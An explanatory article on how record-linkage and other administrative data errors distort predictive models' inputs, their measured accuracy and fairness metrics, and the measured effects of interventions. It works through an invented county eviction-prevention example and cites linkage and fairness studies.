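# Upstream data errors and the evaluation of AI decisions in pipelines

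## What can go wrong with data before an AI system decides?

Public agencies, hospitals and lenders use predictive models and, increasingly, AI agents to help decide whom to inspect, treat, refuse or help. The model usually scores a person from data that other systems have collected, matched and transformed, and its prediction then leads to some action. A *decision pipeline* is a chain of steps like this, in which each step uses the output of the one before. Much of the data is *administrative data*, meaning records that an organisation keeps to run a service, such as benefit, court or hospital files, and that someone later reuses for prediction or research.

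An *upstream error* is an error made before the model decides, or before someone assembles the records used to score its decision. A model can work as designed and still fail a person whose file contains someone else's history. It can also decide well and be scored badly because those records are wrong. Epidemiologists and official statisticians have worked on such errors for decades because their own studies depend on the same files.

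### A county office with 10,000 cases

In an invented example, a county housing office has 10,000 tenants, and each tenant is one case. Within a year, 1,000 of them will lose their homes under a court's eviction order, which is the bad outcome. The office's model scores every tenant on rent arrears, benefit payments and hospital stays, and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. A caseworker then visits each of them. We assume for now that the visits change nothing. Of the 1,000 flagged tenants, 600 lose their homes.

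| | Loses the home | Keeps the home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 8,600 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. *Recall*, which medical writers call *sensitivity*, is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, also 600 of 1,000. The two are equal here only because the office flags as many tenants as lose their homes. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that the model does not flag, here 8,600 of 9,000, or about 96%.

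These figures describe the truth, which the office cannot observe directly. It learns who lost a home from the court's file of eviction orders. The *recorded outcome* is what that file shows for a tenant, which may differ from the true outcome. The court, the benefit agency and the hospitals do not use the office's case numbers.

### Finding the same person in two files

*Record linkage* means deciding which records in one or more files belong to the same person or thing. A shared number makes this easy. The Scandinavian countries give each resident a single number for health care, courts, tax and schooling, and *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) reports that linkage there has only marginal error. Britain has one number for tax and another for English health services, and education data don't reliably contain either. Suppose the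 county also lacks a shared number and has to link records using names, sex, dates of birth and postcodes.

Record linkage starts with cleaning the fields, because exact comparison treats trivial differences as mismatches. In *Probabilistic record linkage*, Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015) tried to join two four-person files on first and last name and got one match out of four. The other three failed to match because of differences in hyphens and capitals, a nickname, and "Steel" for "Steele".

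If the court's file covers a whole region and holds 5,000 orders, the office has 10,000 × 5,000 = 50 million possible pairs, of which 1,000 are correct matches. Linkers reduce the number of comparisons by *blocking*, which means comparing only records that agree on some field, such as the area. An error in that field can rule out a correct pair before anyone compares it. Postcode is an especially poor field to block on for people who have just lost their homes, because their postcode may differ between the two files.

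Some linkers use fixed rules, such as exact agreement on sex, date of birth and postcode. Rules of this kind make few false links, but one missing or mistyped field is enough to lose a true one. The main alternative is a score. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the theory in 1969, and it needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It falls below 1 because of typing errors, missing entries and real changes such as a move.
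- *u* is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. For sex it is about one half, and for a postcode it is tiny.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. When a field agrees, the pair gets a *match weight* of log₂(m/u). When it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. The weights add up, and each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person.

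In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) linked English hospital records of children and young adults. The table shows their probabilities for five fields and the resulting weights.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Day of birth | 0.95 | 0.032 | +4.9 | −4.3 |
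| Month of birth | 0.94 | 0.083 | +3.5 | −3.9 |
| Year of birth | 0.91 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.4 |
| Postcode | 0.68 | 0.00001 | +16.1 | −1.6 |

Before any fields are compared, the chance that a random tenant and court order match is 1,000 in 50 million, or 1 in 50,000, which is −15.6 points on the same scale. If sex, full date of birth and postcode all agree, they add 29.5 points. The total is then 13.9, and the probability of a match is above 99.99%.

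If only the postcode changes, the fields add 11.8 points, the total is −3.8, and the probability drops to about 6.5%. A linker who accepts only likely pairs will reject this one. Yet it may well be the same woman, since people who lose their homes often appear in the next file at a new address. Losing a home is the event the office wants to record, and it makes the record harder to find.

The 6.5% figure is somewhat doubtful. The u for postcode suits a whole country, but within one region more strangers would share a postcode. The calculation also assumes that fields agree or disagree independently, which is false for fields such as street name and postcode. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021), in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, consider the weights fairly robust for ranking pairs but much less so for estimating the probability that a given pair is correct. Comparing names as well would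 help the county, and rare names would help more than common ones. In an example file of seven people called Smith and three called Sayers, Sayers and colleagues find that agreement on "Sayers" multiplies the odds of a match by 5, and agreement on "Smith" by only about 1.6.

Weighting cannot distinguish two people who share every field being compared. Twin sisters at the same address, for example, get the full 29.5 points. In the hospital data, only the health service number and the hospital's own patient number could distinguish twins.

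### Where to set the threshold

Someone picks a cut-off score, and pairs of records that score above it are linked. Some linkers use two cut-offs and, if the file is small enough, send the pairs in between to a human reviewer. A link between records of two different people is a *false match*, and a failure to link two records of the same person is a *missed match*. Raising the cut-off removes some false matches but adds missed ones.

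*Data linkage in medical research* (Harron, 2022) gives an example in which the results depend heavily on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 15, fewer than 1% of the links are false, but 40% of the true matches are lost. At −5, the linkage captures 90% of the true matches, but 30% of the links are false. If the county's 1,000 evictions were linked at these rates, the strict cut-off would find 600 of them and add at most six false ones, so the office would record about 600 evictions. The loose cut-off would find 900 and add about 386 false ones, so the office could record close to 1,290.

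Linkage has its own precision and recall, calculated over pairs of records instead of tenants. With the loose cut-off, the county's linkage has a precision of 70% and a recall of 90%. Its specificity is above 99.999% because nearly all of the 50 million pairs are obvious non-matches, so the office can learn almost nothing about its links from a high specificity.

The trade-off between false and missed matches is smaller when the data are good. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues compared cut-offs for linking about 417,000 hospital records. A relaxed cut-off gave 1.8% false matches and 0.6% missed matches, while a strict one gave 1.4% false and 1.6% missed. For the records from 1998 to 2003, where the health service number was often missing, the strict cut-off lowered false matches from 3.7% to 2.5% but raised missed matches from 2.3% to 6.8%. These rates are estimates because the researchers measured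 them against another linkage, built with extra fields and manual review.

When the matching fields are weak, avoiding false links can mean missing most of the true ones. In *FlexRL*, Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) tested eight methods on two waves of an Italian household survey, matching people only on year and region of birth, sex, marital status and occupation. They knew that 898 people appeared in both waves. Exact agreement on every field found 710 of them but also made 3,494 false links. The most cautious package made no false links but found only 20 people. Their method found 297 and made 103 false links. Doidge and colleagues argue that the quality of the matching fields matters more than the choice of method, and the Italian results fit that view.

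The right cut-off for accepting a link depends on the use. Harron would want a strict one for a system that gives drugs to patients and a looser one for screening invitations, where a stray letter does little harm. The county office might accept doubtful links when it decides whom to visit but refuse them when it decides whose support to end. Often it cannot make that choice, because one team links the files and sees the names, and a different team analyses the result without them. Doidge and colleagues therefore ask linkers to pass on the uncertain links with their weights.

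A high cut-off leaves fewer linked tenants and, less obviously, a group that differs from the rest. The records that still link tend to belong to people with distinctive details, as Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Record Linkage*. A tenant with an unusual birthplace is easier to link than one who shares her details with a dozen others.

### What a wrong link turns into

The damage from a false or missed match depends on what the office does with the link. In *Reflections on modern methods*, Doidge and Harron (2019) classify cases by whether a link counts as a fact in itself, whether it decides who enters the analysis, and whether the files identify each person before anyone links them. The table applies this classification to the county.

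| What the office does with the link | A missed match becomes | A false match can become |
|---|---|---|
| Reads its existence as a fact (a court order means a lost home) | A lost home recorded as kept | A kept home recorded as lost |
| Fetches a value that every tenant should have (last month's benefit payment) | Missing data | Another person's value |
| Uses it to choose who is in a study (tenants with a hospital stay) | A wrongful exclusion | A wrongful inclusion |
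| Builds people out of events (several housing applications, one applicant) | One person split into two | Two people merged into one |

The error in the first row is especially easy to miss. In the standard example, researchers link a group of patients to a register of deaths, count those with a link as dead, and count everyone else as alive. If a match is missed, a dead patient is recorded as alive, and the entry looks the same as a correct one. The county treats the court file the same way, so a tenant whose order fails to link is recorded as housed.

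False matches raise the count and missed matches lower it, so the two errors can cancel in a total. An office that misses 100 evictions and wrongly records 100 others has the right total but wrong records for 200 tenants. That total may be good enough for a yearly statistic, but it is no use for judging individual decisions.

A false match is sometimes detectable because the resulting history is impossible. Sayers and colleagues mention a patient whose linked records show them alive, then dead, then alive again. Most false matches produce a plausible history and go unnoticed.

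When a link is used only to fetch a value, a missed match leaves a visible blank, and the danger lies in how analysts handle it. Dropping every incomplete case changes who is in the data. If the records that fail to link belong to tenants with unstable addresses, the analysts lose the people the office most needs to understand. A false match fetches someone else's value, which does harm only if it differs from the right one. Doidge and Harron give the example of a dead patient linked to another person's death record. The patient is correctly recorded as dead, but the date of death may be wrong.

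When a file lists events and the analyst wants to count people, linkage errors can split one person into several or merge several into one. Two hospital admissions count as one returning patient if the records are linked, and as two patients if they aren't. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues counted 175,773 patients with their best linkage, while the rules the English health service was then using gave 181,395 from the same records. Among patients with no fixed address, the count rose from 782 to 1,031. Splitting also made these patients look less likely to return to hospital, as their odds of readmission relative to patients from less deprived areas fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

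Homeless patients fared so badly because linkage errors are concentrated in certain groups. An error is *differential* when its rate depends on a variable under study, such as the person's group, the treatment or the model's score. In the records from 1998 to 2003, the health service's rules missed 6.8% of matches for white patients, 11.7% for patients in the "Chinese/Other" category and 69.4% for patients with foreign addresses. Doidge and Harron hold that how errors are distributed matters as much as the overall rate. A 2% error rate can be harmless if the errors fall at random, but quite misleading if nearly all of them fall on one of the groups being compared.

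### Errors that do not come from linking

A record can belong to the right person and still be wrong. Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, publishes a catalogue of errors in administrative data. Besides linkage errors, it covers data that measure something other than what the analyst wants, files that leave out people or keep people who have left, and mistakes in typing, coding and editing. *Thirty-three myths and misconceptions about population data* (Christen and Schnell, 2023) gives examples.

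- **Miscoding.** The antidepressant venlafaxine had one code in Australia's pharmaceutical scheme until 1995, a second until 1999 and a third after that. A program that looks for only one of them misses the patients on the others.
- **Stale entries.** Germany's social security database takes down a person's education when the record is new and does not regularly update it. A surgeon who first entered the system as a pupil can still appear there with a low level of schooling.
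- **Broken queries and transfers.** In October 2020 England missed 15,841 positive COVID-19 cases, about a fifth of the total, because an old spreadsheet format could hold only 65,536 rows.

These errors call for different checks. If a value is out of date or miscoded, the person it describes could often correct it on seeing it. A false match adds accurate data about someone else to a person's record. Those data have the right format and fall within a sensible range, so a check for impossible values doesn't catch them. A broken query tends to remove a whole block of cases at once, which a simple row count can reveal, whereas false matches are scattered among correct ones.

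One kind of error can also cause another. Until 2014, a fault in compiling the English hospital data left the postcode blank on most birth records, which made babies' records harder to link. Default values can make different people's records look like a match. Staff who don't know a birthday often enter 1 January, so two strangers who both have that entry agree on day and month. On the weights above, that agreement adds 8.4 points, which multiplies the odds of a match by more than 300.

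### Two places where an error can enter

In the county's pipeline, an error can get into the model's inputs or into the records used to score its decisions. Suppose the benefit file links a struggling tenant to the payments of a better-off person with the same name. Because of the error, the model gives her a low score, no caseworker calls, and she loses her home. An AI agent that looks up a tenant's file itself would get the same wrong inputs, possibly with nobody checking them before it acts.

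Now suppose the inputs are right. The model flags her, the caseworker calls, she loses her home anyway, and the court order isn't linked to her record because she has moved. This error doesn't affect how she was treated, but the evaluation counts a correct flag as a false alarm, and enough entries like hers will shift the model's measured accuracy. To find the input error, the office needs a copy of the values the model received on the day of the decision. Finding the outcome error requires another way of learning who lost a home, such as asking a sample of tenants.

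A single mistake can also cause both errors. Many organisations keep one master table of identities and use it for everything. If the county's table merges two women into one, the second woman's arrears raise the first woman's score, and the second woman's eviction order is later recorded in the first woman's case. The model's prediction of an eviction then matches the recorded outcome and is counted as a success, although the first woman never missed a rent payment and still lives in her flat.

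## How do errors in outcome records change a model's measured accuracy?

The housing office measures its model's accuracy against the evictions it finds by matching tenants to the court file, so missed and false matches change the result. In the county, 600 of the 1,000 flagged tenants and 400 of the others lose their homes, so true precision and true recall are both 60%.

### Missed matches and false matches in the county

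Suppose the linkage misses 20% of evictions among both flagged and unflagged tenants. The records then contain 480 evictions among flagged tenants instead of 600, and 320 among the others instead of 400. Measured precision is 480 of 1,000, or 48%. Measured recall is 480 of 800, still 60%.

Precision falls because each eviction missing from the court file turns a correct flag into an apparent false alarm, while the number of flagged tenants, which precision divides by, stays the same. Recall divides by the number of recorded evictions, so the missing ones reduce its numerator and denominator in the same proportion. The office is in effect calculating recall on a random 80% sample of evictions, which gives the right answer on average.

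If the linkage also attaches a stranger's court order to 2% of the tenants who kept their homes, the records wrongly show 180 more people as evicted. The model flagged few tenants who kept their homes, so 172 of these 180 are unflagged. Precision barely changes, to 48.8%, but recall falls to 49.8% because the office now counts those 172 people as evictions the model missed.

The table adds the *false positive rate*, the share of truly negative cases that the model flags.

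| Records the office uses | Recorded evictions | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 4.4% |
| 20% of evictions missing | 800 | 48% | 60% | 5.7% |
| 2% of other tenants falsely linked | 1,180 | 60.8% | 51.5% | 4.4% |
| Both errors | 980 | 48.8% | 49.8% | 5.7% |

With both errors, the total of 980 evictions looks about right, although precision and recall are each more than ten points too low.

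False matches lower measured recall more when the outcome is rare. If only 100 tenants lost their homes and the model flagged 100 tenants, including 60 of those, the same two error rates would again give a measured precision of 48.8%. Measured recall, however, would be about 18%, because the file would contain 198 false evictions and only 80 real ones.

If the linkage finds a share *s* of the true outcomes and wrongly assigns an outcome to a share *f* of people without one, a model with true precision *P* has a measured precision of *sP* + *f*(1 − *P*). This formula holds only if both kinds of error are unrelated to the model's score.

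### Errors that depend on the score or the group

Linkage errors are often related to the model's scores. The model gives high scores to tenants in arrears, who may move more often than others and be harder to link. Suppose the linkage misses 30% of evictions among flagged tenants and 5% among the rest. The file still holds 800 evictions, but precision is now 42% and recall 52.5%. Flagged tenants can also be easier to link, for instance if caseworkers correct the addresses of the tenants they visit. If the linkage misses 10% of evictions among flagged tenants and 35% among the rest, the file again holds 800, but precision is 54% and recall 67.5%. An office that knows only that a fifth of its evictions are missing can't tell whether its measured recall is too high or too low.

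Errors in outcome records distort fairness audits when the error rates differ between groups. Suppose a model that predicts evictions has a true precision of 60% in each of two groups, and the record linkage randomly misses 10% of evictions in one group and 30% in the other. Measured precision is then 54% in the first group and 42% in the second, so an auditor who compares precision will report a 12-point gap that doesn't exist. The errors don't affect measured recall in either group.

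The office might respond to the 12-point gap by requiring a higher score before it visits anyone in the second group. Tenants there would then get less help because the county is worse at finding their court orders. Errors can also hide a real gap. If true precision in the second group were 77%, measured precision would be 54% in both groups.

### Does linkage quality differ between groups?

Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found large gaps between groups of English hospital patients, but other studies found much smaller ones. Many of these studies link two files and compare people whose records linked with people whose records didn't.

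Randall, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error*, give two reasons to distrust that design, which compares linked and unlinked records. It detects missed matches but not false ones, and it cannot distinguish people whose records the linker missed from people who have no record. In one study that joined a US surgical registry to claims on Medicare, the public insurance programme, patients who failed to link were more likely to lack Medicare cover, so the comparison reflected who had that insurance. In the county, the same design would treat tenants who never went to court as linkage failures.

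Randall and colleagues used four Australian sets of hospital and emergency records, each with between 0.8 million and 19.9 million records. Specialist linkage units had already worked out which records belonged to the same person. The researchers linked each set again with a standard scoring method and compared the results with the units' answers to count false links and missed links.

The differences were mostly small. Link quality was nearly the same for men and women in three of the four datasets. Links were about one percentage point worse for people born from 1980 onwards than for those born before 1950. The largest gaps were between major cities and remote areas. In Western Australia's hospital data, the linkage identified 96.3% of true matches for people in major cities and 89.6% for people in remote areas. In South Australia's emergency data, the figures were 97.1% and 91.8%. The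 pattern for income and social disadvantage reversed between datasets. In New South Wales, links were worse for better-off patients, probably because they more often used private hospitals, whose records in that dataset had no names.

These results are more reassuring about well-kept files than about others. The linkage found 97% to 99% of true matches overall, which leaves little room for groups to differ. The benchmark was itself a linkage, so a match that both linkages missed would have counted as a correct non-match. The researchers also had no data on ethnicity. Earlier work found Indigenous Australians harder to link, and they make up 28% of the population in remote areas but 1% in major cities.

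Errors in a fairly accurate record linkage can still reverse a comparison between groups. Randall and colleagues cite a study of men with and without HIV in which the linkage found an estimated 88.4% of true matches, with a specificity of 99.7%. HIV-positive men appeared to be hospitalised at 0.46 times the rate of the general population. After the linkage improved, their rate was 1.45 times the general population's.

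Gross and Mueller-Smith (2021), in *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records*, used 2.8 million Texas court and prison records that carry an identity number based on fingerprints. The names and dates of birth in those records still contain the errors staff made when entering them. The economists could therefore link the records by name and date of birth alone, then use the identity number to check which links were right.

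They compared a common fixed rule with a machine-learning model. The fixed rule links two records if at least five of six fields agree exactly (first, middle and last name, and day, month and year of birth). The model was a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on a million pairs of records, using the fingerprints to determine whether each pair belonged to the same person.

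| Group | Fixed rule: true matches found | Fixed rule: links that are correct | Learned model: true matches found | Learned model: links that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 81% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| Black | 80% | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| Hispanic | 73% | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| Men | 79% | 92% | 90% | 94% |
| Women | 68% | 97% | 88% | 90% |

The fixed rule leaves an 11-point gap between men and women in the share of matches it finds. The learned model finds more of women's matches and cuts the gap to two points, but the share of women's links that are correct falls from 97% to 90%. If the county linked its evictions at the fixed rule's rates and made no false matches, a model with a true precision of 60% for both sexes would have a measured precision of about 47% for men and 41% for women.

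Human reviewers did not close the gaps. Gross and Mueller-Smith had research assistants judge 5,000 pairs by eye and trained a model on their answers. The model found only 74% of the true matches for Hispanic people, hardly better than the fixed rule. Gross and Mueller-Smith attribute this to reviewers relying too much on names and too little on dates of birth. This matters for the Australian benchmark, which the linkage units built partly by manual review, because reviewers can make the same mistakes as the linkage they are checking.

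The Texas figures come from people in courts and prisons, at least 80% of them men, and may not carry over to a housing office. For example, the Texas links were best for people born in the 1990s, the reverse of the age pattern in Australia. I expect some kind of gap wherever a linkage misses many matches, but only the files in question can show its direction.

### Limits on the truth when some outcomes are hidden

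An office may know roughly how many outcomes are missing from its records without knowing which people's outcomes they are. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, work out how far the true metrics can differ from the measured ones in that case. They assume that records may omit outcomes that happened but never include outcomes that didn't.

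Divide everyone into four shares according to the records: *a* is flagged with an outcome, *b* flagged without one, *c* unflagged with one and *d* unflagged without one. Let α be the hidden share, meaning the people whose outcome happened but is missing, as a share of everyone. The *false negative rate* is the share of truly positive cases that the model fails to flag, or 100% minus recall. The bounds are:

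- True precision lies between *a*/(*a*+*b*) and (*a*+α)/(*a*+*b*).
- The true false negative rate lies between *c*/(*a*+*c*+α) and (*c*+α)/(*a*+*c*+α).
- The true false positive rate lies between (*b*−α)/(*b*+*d*−α) and *b*/(*b*+*d*−α).

At one end of each range, all the hidden outcomes belong to flagged people, and at the other end, all belong to unflagged people. For the county where 20% of evictions are missing from the records, the hidden share is 200 of 10,000, or 2%.

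| Metric | Measured | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48% | 48% | 68% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 32% | 52% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 5.7% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Hiding two percent of tenants is enough to leave precision uncertain by 20 points. The ranges are this wide because the method makes no assumption about who the hidden tenants are.

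The one-sided assumption, that records can miss outcomes but not add false ones, makes measured precision a lower bound on true precision. False matches in the linkage break this assumption. If a model's flags are right 5% of the time, and the linkage misses 10% of outcomes and gives a false one to 2% of people without one, measured precision is 6.4%, higher than the true 5%. Fogliato and colleagues call the assumption implausible in practice and adopt it to keep the exposition simple. The assumption suits an office with a strict linkage cut-off better than one with a loose cut-off.

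### The COMPAS reanalysis

Fogliato and colleagues developed these bounds for arrests. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Critics of the report replied that the tool had equal precision in both groups and was *calibrated*, meaning that defendants with the same score had the same rate of rearrest whatever their race. Several papers then showed that a tool cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates when the groups' rates of recorded reoffending differ. A popular interpretation was that the gaps in error rates merely reflected different rates of rearrest.

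Rearrest depends on policing as well as on reoffending. The evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for drug offences. In US surveys, white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement plays little part.

Fogliato and colleagues asked whether the gaps would disappear if both groups truly reoffended at the same rate. For the rates to be equal, 12% of white defendants must have reoffended without being arrested. For simplicity, they treated the records of Black defendants as complete, so the 12% represents how much more reoffending goes unrecorded among white defendants than among Black defendants.

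COMPAS rated as high risk 23% of the white defendants without a rearrest (the measured false positive rate) and 52% of those with one (a measured false negative rate of 48%). Correcting the records moves the hidden reoffenders from the group without a rearrest to the group that reoffended. If COMPAS had rated more than 23% of them as high risk, moving them lowers the white false positive rate, which was already lower than the rate for Black defendants. If it had rated fewer than 52% of them as high risk, moving them raises the white false negative rate, which was already higher than the rate for Black defendants. Both gaps therefore widen if COMPAS had rated between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk, and no percentage narrows both. At a hidden share of 0.12, the gaps were wider than the measured ones for most ways of dividing up the hidden reoffenders.

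The findings in the tool's favour were also fragile. Twenty hidden reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, would make COMPAS fail a standard statistical test of calibration. Its measured *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, was about 0.69 in both groups. With a hidden share of 0.12, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.84.

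Unrecorded outcomes can also make a calibrated tool look biased. On Pennsylvania sentencing data, a similar tool appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But the tool could have been calibrated if 1,001 reoffenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) had gone undetected among the 31,607 white offenders.

These results don't establish that 12% of white defendants reoffended unnoticed, because that figure assumes that groups offend at equal rates. The widest ranges also require the hidden reoffenders to have extreme scores. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that the error-rate gaps would disappear if groups offended at equal rates.

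In *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) object that it is a strong assumption that errors are one-sided and confined to one group. They allow for false outcomes as well as missing ones, and use the precision and recall of the outcome record. If both are at least 90% in each of two groups, the measured gap in the model's recall between the groups is within 20 percentage points of the true gap. That guarantee is too loose for most audits. In their simulations, even weak assumptions about how the errors relate to the model's predictions narrowed the range considerably.

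### Which fairness criteria survive?

An auditor can choose a criterion that the likely errors don't affect. The table follows from the county arithmetic and assumes that errors are random within each group but more common in one group than the other.

| The criterion compares groups on | With missed matches | With false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged (*demographic parity*) | Correct | Correct |
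| Recall (*equal opportunity*) | Correct | Distorted |
| False positive rate | Distorted | Correct |
| Precision (*predictive parity*) | Distorted | Distorted |

Errors in outcome records don't affect demographic parity because it doesn't use outcomes, but for the same reason it can't show whether the flags are right. *Equalized odds*, which requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates, fails under either type of error.

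A model trained on wrong records may also meet a criterion on those records but break it in use. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies a lender that accepts applicants above some score and must satisfy a fairness criterion. In its main case, the training records mark a fixed share of the creditworthy applicants from a disadvantaged group as bad risks. Equalising acceptance rates or recall across groups on those records also equalises them on correct data, but equalising false positive rates does not. If the records instead mark bad risks from the advantaged group as creditworthy, acceptance rates and false positive rates stay equal on correct data, but recall in general does not. Both results match the table.

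Errors in outcome records can harm applicants even when a fairness criterion still holds. In the main case, the errors lead the lender to require a higher score from both groups, so it rejects more creditworthy people in each. Without any fairness criterion, the errors raise the required score only for the disadvantaged group. In an experiment on US credit scores, such a lender would have rejected every Black applicant even at fairly low error rates.

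The three criteria are less robust to errors in the features, which are the inputs to the score. When Liao and Naghizadeh modeled data that understated the disadvantaged group's scores, all three generally failed, with narrow exceptions. Equal recall still holds if only the scores of applicants who aren't creditworthy are wrong, and equal false positive rates still hold if only the scores of creditworthy applicants are wrong. These exceptions are unlikely to apply to a county that matches some tenants to other people's benefit payments, because those errors can affect both tenants who lose their homes and tenants who keep them.

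### When the decision changes the outcome and the record

Caseworkers visit tenants to prevent evictions, and a visit may also affect what the files show. The example so far has left out both effects. If a visit prevents an eviction, a tenant whom the model rightly flagged keeps her home and counts as a false alarm. If the caseworker updates a tenant's address, a court order against her becomes easier to link to her.

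Suppose visits prevent a third of the evictions among flagged tenants, so that 400 lose their homes instead of 600. Suppose the linkage detects 95% of the evictions among visited tenants and 70% among the rest. The office wants to know how well the model identifies tenants who would lose their homes without a visit. For that outcome, the model's precision and recall are both 60%.

| The office corrects for | Precision | Recall |
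|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 58% |
| Missed matches only | 40% | 50% |
| The effect of the visits only | 57% | 67% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

Correcting only for missed matches moves measured recall further from the truth than making no correction. The uncorrected 58% is nearly right only because the two errors happen to offset each other. Correcting for both errors requires an estimate of how many evictions the visits prevent, which usually takes a trial.

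Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, found signs of this in data from a US programme for patients with serious medical needs. The programme's screening model predicted patients' cost of care as a stand-in for need. A well-known audit had already shown that cost is a poor measure of need, but it assumed that the error was the same for patients inside and outside the programme. Guerdan and colleagues found that using cost wrongly classified 37% of low-need patients outside the programme as needy, and 64% of those inside it. It also missed 39% of needy patients outside the programme and 13% of those inside. These differences are consistent with enrolled patients getting closer supervision and so having higher costs, but they don't prove it, since the programme did not choose its patients at random.

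They then tested partial corrections on simulated data, where they knew what would happen to each person with and without an intervention. The models had to predict the outcome without an intervention. In one setting, the records missed 40% of the true outcomes among people who had no intervention. A model that corrected for the intervention but not for the errors in the records was right 51% of the time. A model trained on the true outcomes but not corrected for the intervention was right 62% of the time. Correcting for both raised accuracy to 74%, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes without intervention.

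One of the two partial models fails because it learns who gets recorded, and the other because it learns a mix of what happens with and without help, which makes the people whom help protects best look safe. A county that retrained its model the second way could stop visiting the tenants who gain most from a visit.

One partial correction worked when the records had equal error rates in both directions. When they missed 20% of the true outcomes and added false ones to 20% of the other people, a model that corrected for the intervention but not for the record errors scored 75%, slightly better than the full correction's 73%. Equal error rates pull every predicted risk towards one half without pushing any across it, so yes-or-no predictions stay the same. The county's error rates are far from equal, since the linkage misses 20% of evictions and adds false ones to 2% of other tenants. The full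 correction also used the true error rates. When Guerdan and colleagues had to estimate those rates from the data, its accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%.

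## How do linkage errors change the measured effect of the decisions?

A model can identify the right tenants and still do no good, for instance if the visits don't prevent evictions. The county can run a randomised trial to find out whether using the model helps. It randomly splits its 10,000 tenants into two groups of 5,000. In the model group, caseworkers visit the tenants the model flags. In the comparison group, nobody gets a visit. After a year, the office links both groups to the court file and compares how many tenants lost their homes.

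Suppose again that visits prevent a third of the evictions among flagged tenants. Then 500 tenants in the comparison group lose their homes (10%) and 400 in the model group (8%), so the true effect is a fall of 2 percentage points in the eviction rate.

### How the effect shrinks

Let *Se* be the sensitivity of the linked court file and *Sp* its specificity, both counted over tenants. If a share *p* of a group truly loses their homes, the file shows

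recorded rate = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*).

Subtracting one group's recorded rate from the other's gives

recorded difference = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × true difference.

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the multiplier is 0.78. The file shows 9.8% evicted in the comparison group and 8.24% in the model group, so the measured reduction is 1.56 percentage points instead of 2. This shrinkage is called *attenuation*.

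Counting homes gives the same result. The visits prevent 100 evictions. The linkage would have found 80 of these if they had happened, but it wrongly links two of the 100 tenants who keep their homes to a stranger's court order. The file therefore shows only 78 fewer evictions, and each home saved appears to cost 28% more than it did.

If the linkage missed 20% of evictions but made no false matches, the measured fall would shrink to 1.6 points, but the relative reduction would still be 20%, because both groups would lose the same proportion of their evictions. If it made false matches but missed no evictions, the measured fall would be almost correct, at 1.96 points, but the relative reduction would appear to be 17%.

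The errors also lower the trial's *statistical power*, the chance that it detects an effect that exists. The county's trial has a 94% chance of finding a statistically significant fall with perfect records, but a 78% chance with these errors. The number of people a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect it measures. The errors shrink the measured effect to 0.78 times its true size, so restoring the lost power takes 1/0.78² = 1.64 times as many tenants. That would be 16,400, but the county has only 10,000. A larger trial would still underestimate the effect, because its estimate would converge on 1.56 points.

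Dividing 1.56 by 0.78 recovers the true effect, but the office needs to know both error rates to do this. Ferman and Finamor (2026), in *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage*, point out that these rates generally can't be determined from a trial and a file of positive outcomes, and they propose an estimate that doesn't require them.

### What exact matching costs a trial

*Dude, Where's My Treatment Effect?* (Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues, 2020) gives the attenuation formula for trials that measure arrests and similar outcomes from administrative files. Researchers running such trials often accept a link only if name and date of birth agree exactly, which they consider cautious because it makes few false matches. But the measured effect shrinks as the sum of the false-match and missed-match rates grows, so a rule that removes a few false matches and adds many missed ones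 makes the estimate worse.

Tahamont and colleagues calculated the loss of power for typical designs. In one example, a trial has 500 people, half the comparison group has the outcome, and the programme changes that rate by a quarter. Without linkage errors, the trial misses the effect 20% of the time, which is a common target. It misses the effect 28% of the time if the two error rates add up to 10%, and 39% of the time if they add up to 20%. In the latter case, getting back to 20% would take about 750 people. A trial of 2,000 people loses little power, but few researchers can afford to run a trial four times the size they need.

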